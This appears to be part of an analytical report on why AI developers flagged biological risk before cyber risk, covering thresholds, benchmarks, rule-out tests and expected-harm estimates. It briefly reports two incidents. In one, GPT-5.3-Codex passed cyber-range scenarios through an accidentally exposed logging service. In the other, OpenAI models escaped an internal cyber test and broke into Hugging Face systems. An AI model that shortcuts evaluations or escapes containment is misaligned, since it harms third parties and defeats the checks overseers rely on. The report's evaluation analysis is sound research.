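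His remark was consistent with OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025), published a month earlier, which listed the model's better handling of long tasks among the main causes of its cyber gains. A model can work with only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and the output of commands quickly fills that window during cyber work. OpenAI had trained this model to keep working across several windows. It scored 76% on a set of hacking puzzles, compared with 27% for GPT-5 in August. OpenAI still kept it below High because it judged that even occasional mistakes, if they formed a consistent pattern, were incompatible with large-scale operations.

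Outside testers saw much less improvement. Irregular found the model's offensive skills similar to GPT-5's or slightly weaker, and METR did not find that the set-up for longer work made it perform significantly better. Both had limited time to experiment with that set-up, so they may have missed some of the gain. Matin's remark is good evidence of why OpenAI expected to flag cyber when it did, but weaker evidence that longer working time had made the models much more dangerous.

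By the same reasoning, flags for autonomy and automated AI research would come later still. In its assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR judged that even a 20-hour time horizon would not be enough for an AI to speed up researchers more than tenfold or to maintain itself independently of people, because both seem to involve work much harder than a 20-hour task.

### Objections from agents, short searches and laboratory work

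An explanation based on advice seems to fit the biology flags, even though OpenAI's first was for ChatGPT agent, a product built to act. Anthropic had already applied ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4, a general-purpose model, and OpenAI soon treated GPT-5 as High in biology too. The explanation also fits OpenAI's decision not to treat ChatGPT agent as High in cyber, despite its tools. The agent's ability to find and combine sources may still have contributed to its biology flag, since an agent can be a better adviser than a chatbot while leaving the laboratory work to a person.

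A more serious objection is that a model may not need to work for long to find a flaw in software. A model can meet OpenAI's High threshold in cyber by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities, without automating an entire attack. Someone could split a large program into pieces and have many copies of a model search them in parallel. METR would not count this as a long task, because the parts are independent.

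Such a search needs only one success, so more attempts raise the chance of success, whereas more steps in a long task lower it. If a model finds a usable flaw in only 1% of attempts, 300 independent attempts have about a 95% chance of finding at least one. OpenAI's security agent Aardvark had found previously unknown vulnerabilities in open-source software by December 2025, before the company's cyber flag.

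Some searches for vulnerabilities are long, which partly explains the delay. In one of OpenAI's tests, the model had to probe web applications without seeing their code, and OpenAI credited the better results of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to its ability to keep working. OpenAI also wanted a model to succeed consistently on the first attempt, partly because repeated attempts are easier to detect. This was OpenAI's reading of its threshold, and a reading that allowed hundreds of tries could have led to an earlier cyber flag. The length of the task therefore explains the delay well for complete attacks but much less well for finding vulnerabilities.

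Laboratory work is also long and often fails, so errors multiply for a person following a model's advice too. But OpenAI's biology threshold concerns how much the model helps the person, and small improvements also multiply. If a person were doing the 32-step task and advice raised their success rate at each step from 95% to 97%, their chance of finishing would double, from 19% to 38%.

This works only if the advice improves the steps where people fail. If one step depends on a manual skill that the model cannot teach, and a novice manages it one time in ten, perfect advice on the other steps cannot raise the chance of finishing above 10% without repeated tries. Finding out how much advice helps with the steps where people fail requires trials with novices in real laboratories.

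People can repeat a failed step, and they may be better than agents at recovering from one. In the human results Ord examined, about half of attempts succeeded on tasks of an hour and a half. With a constant failure rate, fewer than 1% would have succeeded on 12-hour tasks, but more than 20% did. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting earlier failures, though he noted that mixing people of different ability could produce the same pattern. These people were also skilled professionals working on computers, so the result is weak evidence about a beginner in a laboratory. The objection doesn't undermine the explanation of the flags, but it is a reason to doubt that a model good enough for a biology flag would get a novice all the way to a weapon.

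### Critical biology without a human

A model could reach OpenAI's Critical threshold in biology in two ways. It could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, in which case the model is still giving advice. Or it could be connected to tools and equipment and complete the full engineering or synthesis cycle of a regulated or novel biological threat "without human intervention". Biology was flagged first because a human would do the long task, and the second route doesn't need that human.

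If that is why biology came first, the second route should take much longer than High did, and longer than comparable automation in cyber. A model would have to stay reliable over a long task and also cope with the physical world, where its horizons seem far shorter. METR put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. Even for computer tasks that depend on vision, METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter than for software.

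OpenAI treated GPT-6 Astra as Critical in cyber but only High in biology, which fits this prediction. But these decisions do not isolate the effect of long tasks, because Astra also fell short on tests of knowledge that asked it to predict unpublished experiments. A Critical flag in biology based on advice to experts would be weak evidence for or against the explanation. A model that ran a complete laboratory cycle but still could not complete long cyber operations would be strong evidence against it.

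Automated laboratories could bring the second route closer even if models got no better at handling physical objects. If machines did the handling and the model only sent them instructions, much of the work would become a long computer task, more like the ones on which horizons have been rising fastest. Samples and equipment would still have faults, and the model would have to notice and correct them with nobody at the bench.

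## A lower bar for biology because the harm could be greater

Anthropic and OpenAI may also have flagged biology first because they were willing to act on weaker evidence there. A company that fears a pandemic has reason to add safeguards as soon as it thinks a model might help someone cause one. The best place to look for such a lower bar is each company's first flag, in 2025, because both companies acted while admitting that they did not know whether their models were dangerous enough to require safeguards.

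### Anthropic's decision on Claude Opus 4

Anthropic made part of this decision before it had a model to test. According to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company decided after launching Claude Sonnet 3.7 to give its next most advanced model stronger protections, even if it had not yet established that the model needed them. It wanted the protections ready before they became mandatory, and it expected to need practice to get them right.

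The tests of Opus 4 then gave Anthropic a reason to go ahead. The model clearly outperformed Sonnet 3.7 on some tasks that stand in for weapons work, and some outside testers told Anthropic that it behaved qualitatively differently from any model they had tried. Anthropic also gave people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, while others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Biodefense experts graded the plans, and Anthropic reported that people using Opus 4 scored much higher and made far fewer critical mistakes. But a good plan is far from enough to produce a weapon, and Anthropic called these trials imperfect proxies because they left out materials, hands-on skill and persistence.

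Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, explained the decision to TIME by saying the company wanted to "bias towards caution" if it was unsure whether a model could help a novice terrorist make a far more destructive weapon (Perrigo, *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*). He said Opus 4 was "close enough that we can't rule it out", but did not claim to know that it was risky.

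Even with the lower bar, Anthropic did not apply ASL-3 to every new model. Claude Sonnet 4, released alongside Opus 4, had also improved on Sonnet 3.7, but Anthropic judged the improvement modest and the model not close to the threshold, so it did not apply ASL-3. Because the policy and the feared harm were the same for both models, the difference in treatment came from their capabilities.

### OpenAI's decision on ChatGPT agent

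OpenAI had even less evidence two months later. It lacked "definitive evidence" that ChatGPT agent met the High threshold, and its test results were mixed. Most of the comparisons were with o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI had released in April without treating it as High.

| Biology test | ChatGPT agent's result |
|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting, 350 questions | No better than earlier models |
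| ProtocolQA, 108 questions | Best score so far, but below the experts' median of 42% |
| Virology Capabilities Test, 25 selected questions | Similar to o3 |
| Two unpublished SecureBio tests, 20 selected questions | Below o3 |
| World-Class Bio, 10 selected questions | 4 correct, against an average of 1.5 for o3 |

The World-Class Bio result is the most striking, but it is weak evidence by itself. SecureBio chose ten questions that required a thorough literature search and that o3 usually got wrong. If the questions were equally hard, a model no better than o3 would get four or more right about one time in twenty. The poor result on the two unpublished tests is also doubtful, because the agent seemed to change during testing and began to answer after a single short step of reasoning. SecureBio concluded that the agent was roughly at o3's level, except on tasks where finding and combining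 several sources helped.

OpenAI also asked seven biosafety and biosecurity experts to spend three to five hours each with a version of the model that would not refuse their requests. They rated the model's success on the tasks they tried at about 7.7 out of 10. They thought it could greatly help graduate students and researchers from neighboring fields who already had laboratory experience. Less experienced users would still need practical skill and judgment, and some of the model's mistakes could set back even a semi-experienced person by months. The experts were therefore most confident about people with more training than the novices OpenAI's threshold covers.

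OpenAI justified the flag by writing that its earlier models were already "on the cusp" of High, and that recent improvements might each look minor but could together carry a model over the threshold. This is a sensible way to handle gradual progress, since a company that waits for a single large jump might never act. But the date of the flag then depended a good deal on judgment. OpenAI could have defended flagging o3 in April, or waiting for the model after ChatGPT agent.

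According to Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent*, Boaz Barak of OpenAI's safety staff thought that launching the agent without thorough protections would have been "deeply irresponsible".

At the same launch, OpenAI rated ChatGPT agent below High in cyber. The agent did about as well as o3 on hacking puzzles, and no model completed OpenAI's simulated attack on a small retailer's network, with or without hints. The agent had therefore improved little on most tests in both biology and cyber, but OpenAI believed that its predecessors had been close to the High threshold only in biology. That could mean that OpenAI accepted weaker evidence in biology, or that the biology threshold was easier to reach.

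### The argument from severity

The usual reason for accepting weaker evidence is the size of the possible harm. Kaplan told Perrigo that most other dangerous things a terrorist could do might kill 10 or 100 people, whereas COVID had killed millions. Anthropic made the same point a few months later when explaining its focus on biology, saying that a virus can spread far beyond where someone releases it, while most weapons have local effects. Whoever starts an epidemic also has no way to stop it, though vaccines and quarantines may slow it.

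Cyberattacks can spread too. NotPetya, malicious software released in Ukraine in 2017, damaged companies around the world. But its costs were mainly financial, and victims of such an attack can patch their systems and restore at least some of their data. A cyberattack on hospitals or power supplies could kill people, but it is harder to see how one would kill millions.

Severity matters only if an attack is plausible, so Anthropic also argued that materials and equipment are becoming easier to get. It still classed the risk as a low-probability, high-impact scenario, and said its own staff disagreed about how large the risk was and even about whether anyone could estimate it meaningfully.

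Severity can lower the bar, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a developer has to act once a model raises expected deaths by 1,000 a year. If an event would kill a million people, a rise of 0.1 percentage points in its yearly probability is enough, since 0.1% of a million is 1,000. If the event would kill 10,000 people, the probability has to rise by 10 percentage points.

If the developer's tests can show only that the model raises the probability by no more than one point, they clear the model for the smaller event, where the limit is ten points, but not for the larger event, where the true increase could be ten times the limit. The developer would then flag the model as a precaution for the larger event only, even though its tests are equally good and its tolerance for expected deaths is the same in both cases. Anthropic and OpenAI do not appear to have published a calculation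 like this, but the wording "cannot rule out" is what one would expect if they reasoned this way.

The severity of the possible harm influenced what the companies worked on. Anthropic's threshold also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, but the automated filters it introduced with Opus 4 covered only biological weapons at first. OpenAI prioritizes its biological tests over its chemical ones, also because the harm could be more severe. But a company can focus on biology without requiring less evidence of risk there, so these choices are better evidence of the companies' priorities than of a lower bar for biology.

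### Cyber and biology on one scale

To find out whether a developer applied a lower bar, one would have to measure both domains in the same units. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, a paper from July 2026, try to do this with expected harm. For each type of attack they multiply three quantities:

expected harm per year = attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success

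They calculate this with and without AI, and the difference is the harm that AI adds. They then adjust for how the developer releases the model, because a model that anyone can download exposes the public to more misuse than one restricted to approved customers.

Anterola and colleagues can roughly fill in the formula for cyber. They start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. They calculate that a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, if anyone could use it through an ordinary paid service, would add about $68 billion a year to that cost. Almost three quarters of the increase comes from common crimes such as phishing and business fraud. They chose most of the inputs themselves and call them illustrative, so the $68 billion figure is a structured guess. It also leaves out any help the model would give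 defenders.

The formula for biological risk measures harm in casualties, but it has no values for attempts per year or harm per success. Sophisticated biological attacks have been so rare that the historical rate is effectively zero, and there is almost no record to check an estimate against. The formula breaks the chance of success into stages that an attacker must complete in order. A model's help matters little unless it comes at the stages where attackers fail, so calculating that chance would require estimates of how much the model helps at each stage. No one has published a set of estimates that covers every stage and that several companies accept.

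Without those numbers, the paper can't show that biology deserved a lower bar. Its cyber figure even gives a reason to doubt it, because frequent small harms can add up to as much as a rare disaster. Anterola and colleagues don't convert deaths into dollars in biology because people would dispute the rate. But assuming $10 million per death, $68 billion equals about 6,800 deaths a year. In the invented example above, a rise of almost 0.7 percentage points in the yearly chance of a million-death event would cause the same expected harm. Someone who thought a model raised that chance by less would have had more reason to worry about cyber, if the cyber estimate was roughly right.

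A developer could reasonably reply that a million deaths at once are worse than a million spread over many small events, because a pandemic can also disrupt hospitals, trade and government. This is a judgment about how to value catastrophes, and a calculation of expected harm includes it only if someone adds it.

The paper's proposed minimum standards are a better guide to the bar than its dollar figures. In cyber, Anterola and colleagues would require stronger safeguards once a model can complete AISI's 32-step simulated attack at a rate distinguishable from zero, within a fixed computing budget. No model did so until April 2026. In biology, they describe a standard that no one can yet apply. Expert estimates, combined in a simulation, would have to show a large increase in an attack's chance of success, such as a doubling, and the increase would have to come mainly from the practical stages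 where attackers are likely to fail.

If developers had waited for evidence of this kind, they would have flagged cyber first, in April 2026, and would still not have flagged biology. This supports the view that companies flagged biology first because they accepted weaker evidence than proof of a complete capability. OpenAI also flagged GPT-5.3-Codex for cyber risk before the model had met even this minimum standard, which counts against the idea that the company was especially demanding in cyber.

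### The cost of safeguards

A developer deciding whether to act under uncertainty should also consider what it would lose by acting unnecessarily. The more it would lose, the more evidence it will want. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the worst biological event is 100 times as harmful as the worst cyber event, and that the developer would lose a tenth as much by adding biological safeguards as by adding cyber safeguards. If it acts whenever the expected harm exceeds that loss, it should act on a biological risk at a thousandth of the probability it would require for a cyber risk.

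Biological safeguards probably affect fewer people. Few users of a general chatbot need detailed help with dangerous pathogens, and Anthropic designed its filters for Opus 4 to block only a narrow class of information. It expected them to interfere with legitimate requests in only a small part of its traffic, and let vetted organizations apply for exemptions. Kaplan told Perrigo that Anthropic was trying to block the worst biological weapons, such as those that could start a pandemic, rather than every one that could kill people. He had also said the company did not want to affect its customers.

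A similar filter would be harder to design for cyber. A request to find the weaknesses in a piece of software can look the same whether the programmer intends to fix them or exploit them. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) says that companies have to weigh the benefits to defenders when they judge cyber risk, because many of the skills are useful to both attackers and defenders. The Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

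Defensive benefits can raise the bar, both because restrictions would limit them and because they offset some of the harm from leaving a model unrestricted. Anterola and colleagues calculate that if better defenses cancelled 75% of the added harm from common cybercrime, their total would fall from about $68 billion to $31 billion. A High rating in cyber is also more burdensome under OpenAI's framework, because it requires safeguards on large-scale use inside the company that a High rating in biology does not.

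However, no developer appears to have said that it flagged biology sooner because the safeguards were less burdensome. The Forum discusses the burden of restrictions in cyber without comparing it with biology, and Anthropic's remarks about narrow filters concern how it designed the safeguards. This explanation is therefore an inference. The burden of safeguards should not affect whether a model has reached a capability threshold, but it could easily influence a close decision. The policies are voluntary, and each company judges its own compliance.

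There is also some evidence against giving the burden of safeguards much weight. Part of the expense of ASL-3 has nothing to do with users, because it comes from more than 100 security controls that Anthropic introduced to stop outsiders from stealing the model. A company can also reduce the burden on defenders by giving trusted customers wider access, as OpenAI did when it released GPT-5.5 in April 2026. If this works well, a cyber flag need not be much more burdensome than a biology flag.

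### What the companies had to rule out

OpenAI flagged cyber risk in February 2026 because it couldn't rule out High capability, the same reason it had given for its biology flag. If OpenAI was equally cautious in both domains, caution alone can't explain why the biology flag came almost seven months earlier.

The best explanation is that OpenAI had less to rule out in cyber when it flagged ChatGPT agent for biology, because its cyber threshold requires a more advanced capability. To clear the model in biology, OpenAI would have needed to be confident that it could not meaningfully help a beginner, which was difficult when several models already matched specialists on troubleshooting questions. The cyber threshold only required ruling out that the model could remove the bottlenecks to large-scale operations, and it plainly could not do that yet, since it failed to finish a simulated attack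 on a small retailer even with hints.

Industry discussions show a similar difference. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2025), published ten days before Opus 4, describes broad agreement that a model reaches the biological threshold if it significantly helps people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat. Because information may not be enough without a laboratory and materials, the brief recommends using the threshold mainly to decide when to assess a model further or add safeguards, as Anthropic and OpenAI did. The Forum also found agreement on a cyber threshold for helping people with little expertise, but the help had to enable sophisticated attacks. Most companies had a threshold for fully or mostly automated attacks as well, and several specified well-protected targets.

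The bar for biology was lower in the sense that OpenAI's biology threshold required less capability from the model. OpenAI may have demanded equally strong evidence in both domains and still have reached the biology threshold earlier. It need not have tolerated less harm in biology either, since it uses the same definition of severe harm in every domain. A beginner who succeeded with a contagious pathogen could cause harm on that scale, but one who broke into a company almost certainly could not, so a cyber threshold tied to the same harm has to involve greater scale or harder targets.

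OpenAI has not explained its thresholds in quite these terms, but the reasoning fits the definitions it published. It also suggests that a different cyber threshold could easily have changed the order. If OpenAI had defined High in cyber as helping a beginner carry out a known kind of attack, it might well have had to flag cyber by the summer of 2025. But that threshold would have covered a great deal of ordinary crime, most of it far less harmful than what the framework was written to prevent.

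## Whether biology was easier to test or harder to rule out

How much a developer has to rule out also depends on what its tests can rule out, and there are two opposing explanations for why biology came first. One is that biology was easy to test. Developers had inexpensive sets of questions with experts' scores to compare against, so they noticed progress there early. The other is that biology was hard to test, because checking whether a novice with a model could really make a weapon is expensive. Once models do well on the questions, a developer has little evidence left to argue that they are safe.

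If biology was flagged first because it was easy to test, better cyber tests should have led to an earlier flag for cyber risk. If biology was flagged first because the danger was hard to rule out, better tests should have delayed the cyber flag by showing what the models still could not do.

### The case for easier tests

In June 2025, a few weeks after Anthropic's flag, Epoch AI examined how eight AI companies tested for biological risk. Benchmarks, meaning sets of questions that a computer can grade, made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Epoch AI noted that only benchmarks give scores that outsiders can easily compare between companies and over time. Most of the public benchmarks also came with experts' scores, so a safety committee could understand a result such as "better than most virologists" without much further analysis.

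OpenAI's cyber tests were less developed than its biology tests at the time. OpenAI introduced its main simulation of complete attacks in April 2025, with only two scenarios. Even in February 2026, its published cyber results compared models with one another and with internal pass marks, but not with people. A developer could therefore have had a clearer picture of its models' progress in biology than in cyber.

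Cyber also had tests that were easy to run. Developers had long used capture-the-flag puzzles, in which the model must break into a program or system to find a hidden piece of text. A computer can grade these as easily as a multiple-choice question, and OpenAI ran them on the same models it tested for biology.

An easy test can also clear a model as well as flag it. Anthropic had tested Claude Sonnet 3.7 for biology too, and cleared it. Easy tests can explain how the companies knew their models had learned so much biology, but not why they added safeguards while saying they had no proof of danger.

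### The case for a danger that is hard to rule out

SecureBio wrote in August 2026 that biological capability risk is "harder to observe, measure, and understand than cyber risk". It thought the point at which a model becomes dangerous was better defined in cyber, where a model can find and exploit a weakness within a computer system. In biology, where a person still has to do the physical work, it expected the danger to grow gradually as models became more helpful, with no single clear threshold.

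SecureBio makes biological tests and was arguing for more government support for testing, so it had an interest in saying that measurement was difficult. It also wrote more than a year after the first models were flagged. Anthropic's account is closer to the decisions. When it revised its Responsible Scaling Policy in February, Anthropic (2026) described biology as a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the tests that were quick and easy to run, so it could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but those tests were not enough to make a strong case that the risk was high.

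Anthropic had reasoned this way before its first flag. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) quotes the Sonnet 3.7 report, in which Anthropic called one set of biology questions saturated and no longer "a valid rule-out evaluation". A test is saturated when models score so highly that it can barely distinguish between them. In its report on Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, Anthropic described one type of hacking puzzle as an effective rule-out test, because a model without the skills to solve it was unlikely to carry out attacks alone or to help experts much. Anthropic therefore still had a cyber test it trusted to clear a model after at least one of its biology tests could no longer do so.

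### What failing and passing a test tell a developer

A rule-out test measures an ability a model would need to be dangerous. A model that cannot spot mistakes in a laboratory procedure probably can't guide a novice through one, so failing such a test is good evidence of safety, while passing shows only that the model has one of the abilities it would need. According to *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), one key premise of arguments that a system is safe is that if a model does not show a capability in testing, it probably cannot use that capability to cause harm.

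Failing a test can be much stronger evidence that a model is safe than passing it is that the model is dangerous, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 100 out of every 1,000 new models are dangerous, and a developer adds safeguards whenever it thinks the chance of danger is above 5%. Dangerous models pass a set of biology questions 95% of the time. Harmless models pass 60% of the time, because they were trained on the same textbooks. Of the 365 models that fail, only five are dangerous, so a failure lowers the chance of danger from 10% to 1.4%, and the developer does not add safeguards. Of the 635 that pass, 95 are dangerous, so a pass raises the chance only to 15%. That is still above 5%, so the developer adds safeguards even though the model is probably harmless.

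Now suppose 80% of dangerous models but only 10% of harmless ones pass a second test that is closer to the real task. Most of the models that passed the questions will fail this test, so the developer can clear them after all.

| Result | Dangerous models | Harmless models | Chance of danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails the questions | 5 | 360 | 1.4% |
| Passes the questions | 95 | 540 | 15% |
| Passes the questions, fails the realistic test | 19 | 486 | 3.8% |
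| Passes both | 76 | 54 | 58% |

All 635 models that passed the questions get safeguards if there is no second test, but only 130 do if there is one. If cyber had a realistic second test and biology did not, a developer would flag biology sooner, even if its models were equally likely to be dangerous in both fields.

Saturation makes the first test even less useful. If harmless models pass 95% of the time, as dangerous ones do, hardly any model fails, and the chance that a model is dangerous is still 10% after it passes.

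Harder questions may not solve this. A test can rule out danger only if nearly every dangerous model would pass it. Someone copying a known threat may never need the answer to a question that most virologists get wrong, so a model could fail that question and still be dangerous. The second test has to be closer to the real task. In cyber that is a simulated attack, and in biology it usually involves people working in a laboratory.

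Testers also have to get the model to perform as well as it can. If they do this so badly that half of all dangerous models fail the questions, along with 70% of harmless ones, a model that fails still has a 7% chance of being dangerous, so the developer can't clear it. Stein-Perlman describes a real case in which other researchers repeated Meta's cyber tests with better methods and raised the score on one set from 5% to 100%. The model still wasn't dangerous, but Meta was wrong to argue that its tests had shown this.

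### How cyber tests kept clearing models

OpenAI replaced or extended its cyber tests as its models improved. Deep Research, an OpenAI product that searches the web and writes reports, had solved 70% of the company's professional-level puzzles. Stein-Perlman complained in June 2025 that OpenAI still considered its models too weak on these puzzles but had not said what score would worry it. In July OpenAI revised the set, adding newer puzzles and removing trivial ones. GPT-5 scored 27% on the revised set in August, according to OpenAI. The two scores are not comparable, but the new set gave OpenAI a test its models mostly failed.

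That room did not last long, because GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% on the puzzles in November. OpenAI might have had to flag cyber then if it had relied on the puzzles alone, but it required a model to do well on two other tests as well before treating it as High.

Each test corresponded to one of three skills that OpenAI had found in past attacks causing severe harm. The puzzles tested whether a model could find and exploit difficult weaknesses. OpenAI gave the model 16 attempts at each puzzle and counted success within 12, so the score reflects the model's best performance.

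CVE-Bench, a public benchmark, tested how consistently the model could find and exploit real flaws in web applications without being given a description of them. OpenAI ran 34 of the 40 challenges three times each and scored the model on how often a single attempt succeeded.

The third test, OpenAI's Cyber Range, is an emulated network in which the model has to plan and carry out a complete attack. It grew from two scenarios in April 2025 to 11 by December. The model gets 16 attempts at each scenario and passes if one succeeds. By November, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max could pass a scenario about an online retailer, apparently the one ChatGPT agent had failed in July.

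The *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025), published on 18 December, reported that GPT-5.2-Codex had the best puzzle results of any OpenAI model so far. It passed eight of the 11 scenarios on the range, one fewer than GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group and leadership concluded that the model was not consistent enough to be rated High. OpenAI expected later models to cross the threshold soon.

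Seven weeks later, GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model to reach the pass mark on all three tests. By then, OpenAI had added four harder range scenarios and ran both models on all 15.

| Test | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex | Main limit stated by OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional capture-the-flag | Best score so far | About the same | Isolated skills and scripted routes |
| CVE-Bench | 87% | 90% | Covers only web applications |
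| Cyber Range, 15 scenarios | 53% (8 passed) | 80% (12 passed) | No realistic defenses, and less clutter than a real network |

OpenAI called excellent results on all three tests "necessary but not sufficient" for High, because a model could achieve them and still fail against a well-defended target. A model that misses any of the pass marks, which OpenAI calls "canary thresholds", is therefore below High. GPT-5.3-Codex reached all three, and OpenAI flagged it because the tests could no longer rule out High. Anthropic had flagged Opus 4 in biology for a similar reason.

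The published results do not show a large improvement in consistency. CVE-Bench consisted of about 102 attempts, so the rise from 87% to 90% amounts to three more successes, which could easily be chance. The range shows a clearer improvement, but it gives a model that completes a scenario once in 16 attempts the same credit as one that completes it every time. OpenAI's study of how the model behaved during the attacks provides better evidence of consistency than either score. OpenAI reported that the model was the first to reliably complete a scenario with unstable connections, which required long coordination and recovery from failure.

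Outside tests were less alarming. Irregular found that GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded in 86% of attempts at simulated network attacks, compared with 68% for GPT-5.2-Codex. But the general-purpose GPT-5.2 Thinking succeeded every time, and it was also better than GPT-5.3-Codex at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of the challenges in CyScenarioBench, Irregular's test of attacks with many stages, but OpenAI still flagged it. OpenAI may not have considered passing that test necessary for a High rating, or it may have been unwilling to clear the model because of an outside test after it had passed all of OpenAI's own tests.

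### What a realistic test costs

A developer can rerun a simulated attack with each new model. Irregular calculated the average cost of using GPT-5.2-Codex per successful run.

| Type of challenge | Cost per success |
|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting vulnerabilities | $5.90 |
| Avoiding detection | $17.90 |
| Simulated network attacks | $32.80 |

These figures leave out the much larger cost of designing the challenges and building the networks, but developers pay that cost once and can spread it over many models. AISI's 32-step exercise works the same way. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) reused results from it, with five runs per model, to study how performance changes with the amount of computing.

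Testers can also repair a simulation and run it again. GPT-5.3-Codex first passed two of OpenAI's scenarios by using a logging service the company had accidentally left exposed. After OpenAI closed the gap and repeated the tests, the model solved one scenario as intended and failed the other. A similar mistake discovered halfway through a laboratory trial could ruin weeks of work.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* illustrates what a realistic biological test involves. For eight weeks, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on harmless stand-ins for the steps in producing a virus. Some had language models and the internet, and others had only the internet. With full attendance, the 39 four-hour sessions would have taken almost 24,000 hours of participants' time. So few people completed the main sequence of tasks that the trial could not rule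 out either a large benefit from the models or a large disadvantage.

The trial began on 26 June 2025, a month after Anthropic's flag, and ended on 22 August, five weeks after OpenAI's. The results appeared in February 2026. By then, stronger models had been released, including several from OpenAI. Anthropic, which supported the research, gave this delay as one reason laboratory evidence remained ambiguous.

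A more convincing trial would cost even more. *Dangerous capability tests should be harder*, a 2024 essay, describes a trial that would give each novice $50,000 and three months to make a relatively harmless virus from start to finish, including finding the method and buying the equipment. Half would have an AI mentor. With as many participants as the 2025 trial, the grants alone would cost about $7.7 million. The essay also predicted that models might match experts on every existing test by 2025 or 2026 while many decision-makers still found the evidence too weak to justify costly action.

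The comparison is somewhat unfair because the cyber simulations test a model working alone. A trial of whether novices could carry out cyberattacks with a model's help would also need many people and several weeks. Biological risk is harder to test partly because its threshold concerns how much a model helps a person.

Realistic cyber tests have become riskier too. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes how OpenAI's models escaped from an internal cyber test in July 2026 and broke into systems at Hugging Face, another AI company. As models improve, testers will have to spend more on isolation and monitoring. This was a smaller obstacle when OpenAI was clearing its models in 2025. Biology tests have a firmer limit, because no responsible developer would have people make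 and release a real weapon to find out whether a model had helped.

### Whether the biology tests measure weapons risk

Epoch AI concluded that the companies' tests did not provide strong evidence that models could enable amateurs to develop biological weapons. It considered high scores "highly ambiguous", though a low score was a good sign that a model added little risk. Epoch AI thought the virology test was the most informative of the common benchmarks. It was less impressed by ProtocolQA, which tests whether a model can find an error added to a published protocol. It is unclear how much this ability matters, since an attacker could look up the correct version.

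Epoch AI's other main objection was secrecy. In Anthropic's trial of plans for acquiring a weapon, the threshold for significant additional risk was five times the score of people with only the internet. That group scored 25%, which seemed to put the threshold at 125%. Anthropic had not published the range of possible scores, so readers could not tell whether a model could ever cross the threshold. Epoch AI accepted that companies should keep some details secret to avoid helping attackers, but doubted that this explained such basic omissions.

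*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations* (2025) later compared companies' reports with STREAM, a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, and found similar gaps. OpenAI's report on o3 fully or partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for ProtocolQA and eight of 22 for a set of long-form questions. No test for Claude Opus 4 met more than 11 of 23, and none for Gemini 2.5 Pro met more than five of 19. These counts measure how well the companies explained their tests, and a poorly explained test can still be a good one. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) called for more precisely targeted and more rigorous research on biological risk.

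Stein-Perlman had the opposite objection, that companies had failed to show that their models were safe. OpenAI's o3 matched or beat experts on three of four biology tests, and OpenAI called the fourth nearly saturated, yet the company did not explain why it considered the model below High. Google DeepMind reported Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on six multiple-choice tests without comparing them with human scores. Anthropic repeatedly noted that Claude Sonnet 4 was less capable than Opus 4, but a model can be weaker than Opus 4 and still be dangerous.

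The developers have conceded some of the limits of these tests. Anthropic wrote that it needed to know more than how well a model performs on a quiz, so it ran planning trials. In its Claude 4 report, it said that it did not know how uplift in a test translated into uplift in the world, and that it had funded longer studies of laboratory skills. OpenAI's TroubleshootingBench avoids one weakness of ProtocolQA because an attacker could not look up its procedures. Neither company has claimed that a written test proves a novice could make a weapon.

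Their best reply is that a precautionary flag does not need such proof. Epoch AI found the evidence of danger weak but still judged Anthropic's decision to apply ASL-3 largely justified, because the tests had made the danger plausible and could not rule it out. It also warned that laboratory trials might not settle the question. They could exaggerate a model's help by providing equipment that an attacker would have to find, or understate it because participants have less time and motivation than a real attacker.

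Cyber tests have similar weaknesses. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) found that many companies' cyber thresholds rely only on benchmarks or narrow scenarios and have little connection to evidence of harm. It also describes a November 2025 investigation in which Anthropic found that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used AI to carry out 80–90% of the tactical work in a spying campaign. That was three months before OpenAI's cyber flag. Developers may therefore have cleared models that were more useful to attackers than their tests indicated.

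### Which explanation fits the record better

The difficulty of ruling out danger explains the flags better than the ease of testing does. More and harder cyber tests delayed the cyber flag because OpenAI's models kept failing some of them. Anthropic and OpenAI also said they raised their precautionary flags because they could not rule the danger out.

Easy biology tests still contributed by raising the concern sooner. Without the virology questions, the companies would have had less reason to think that their models could help a novice. They then could not dismiss the concern because they had no quick and realistic follow-up test.

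However, the explanation does not account for the exact dates. In Stein-Perlman's reading, OpenAI's biology tests could no longer rule out the danger for o3, but the company still released the model without a High flag. How close a model was to the threshold remained a matter of judgment.

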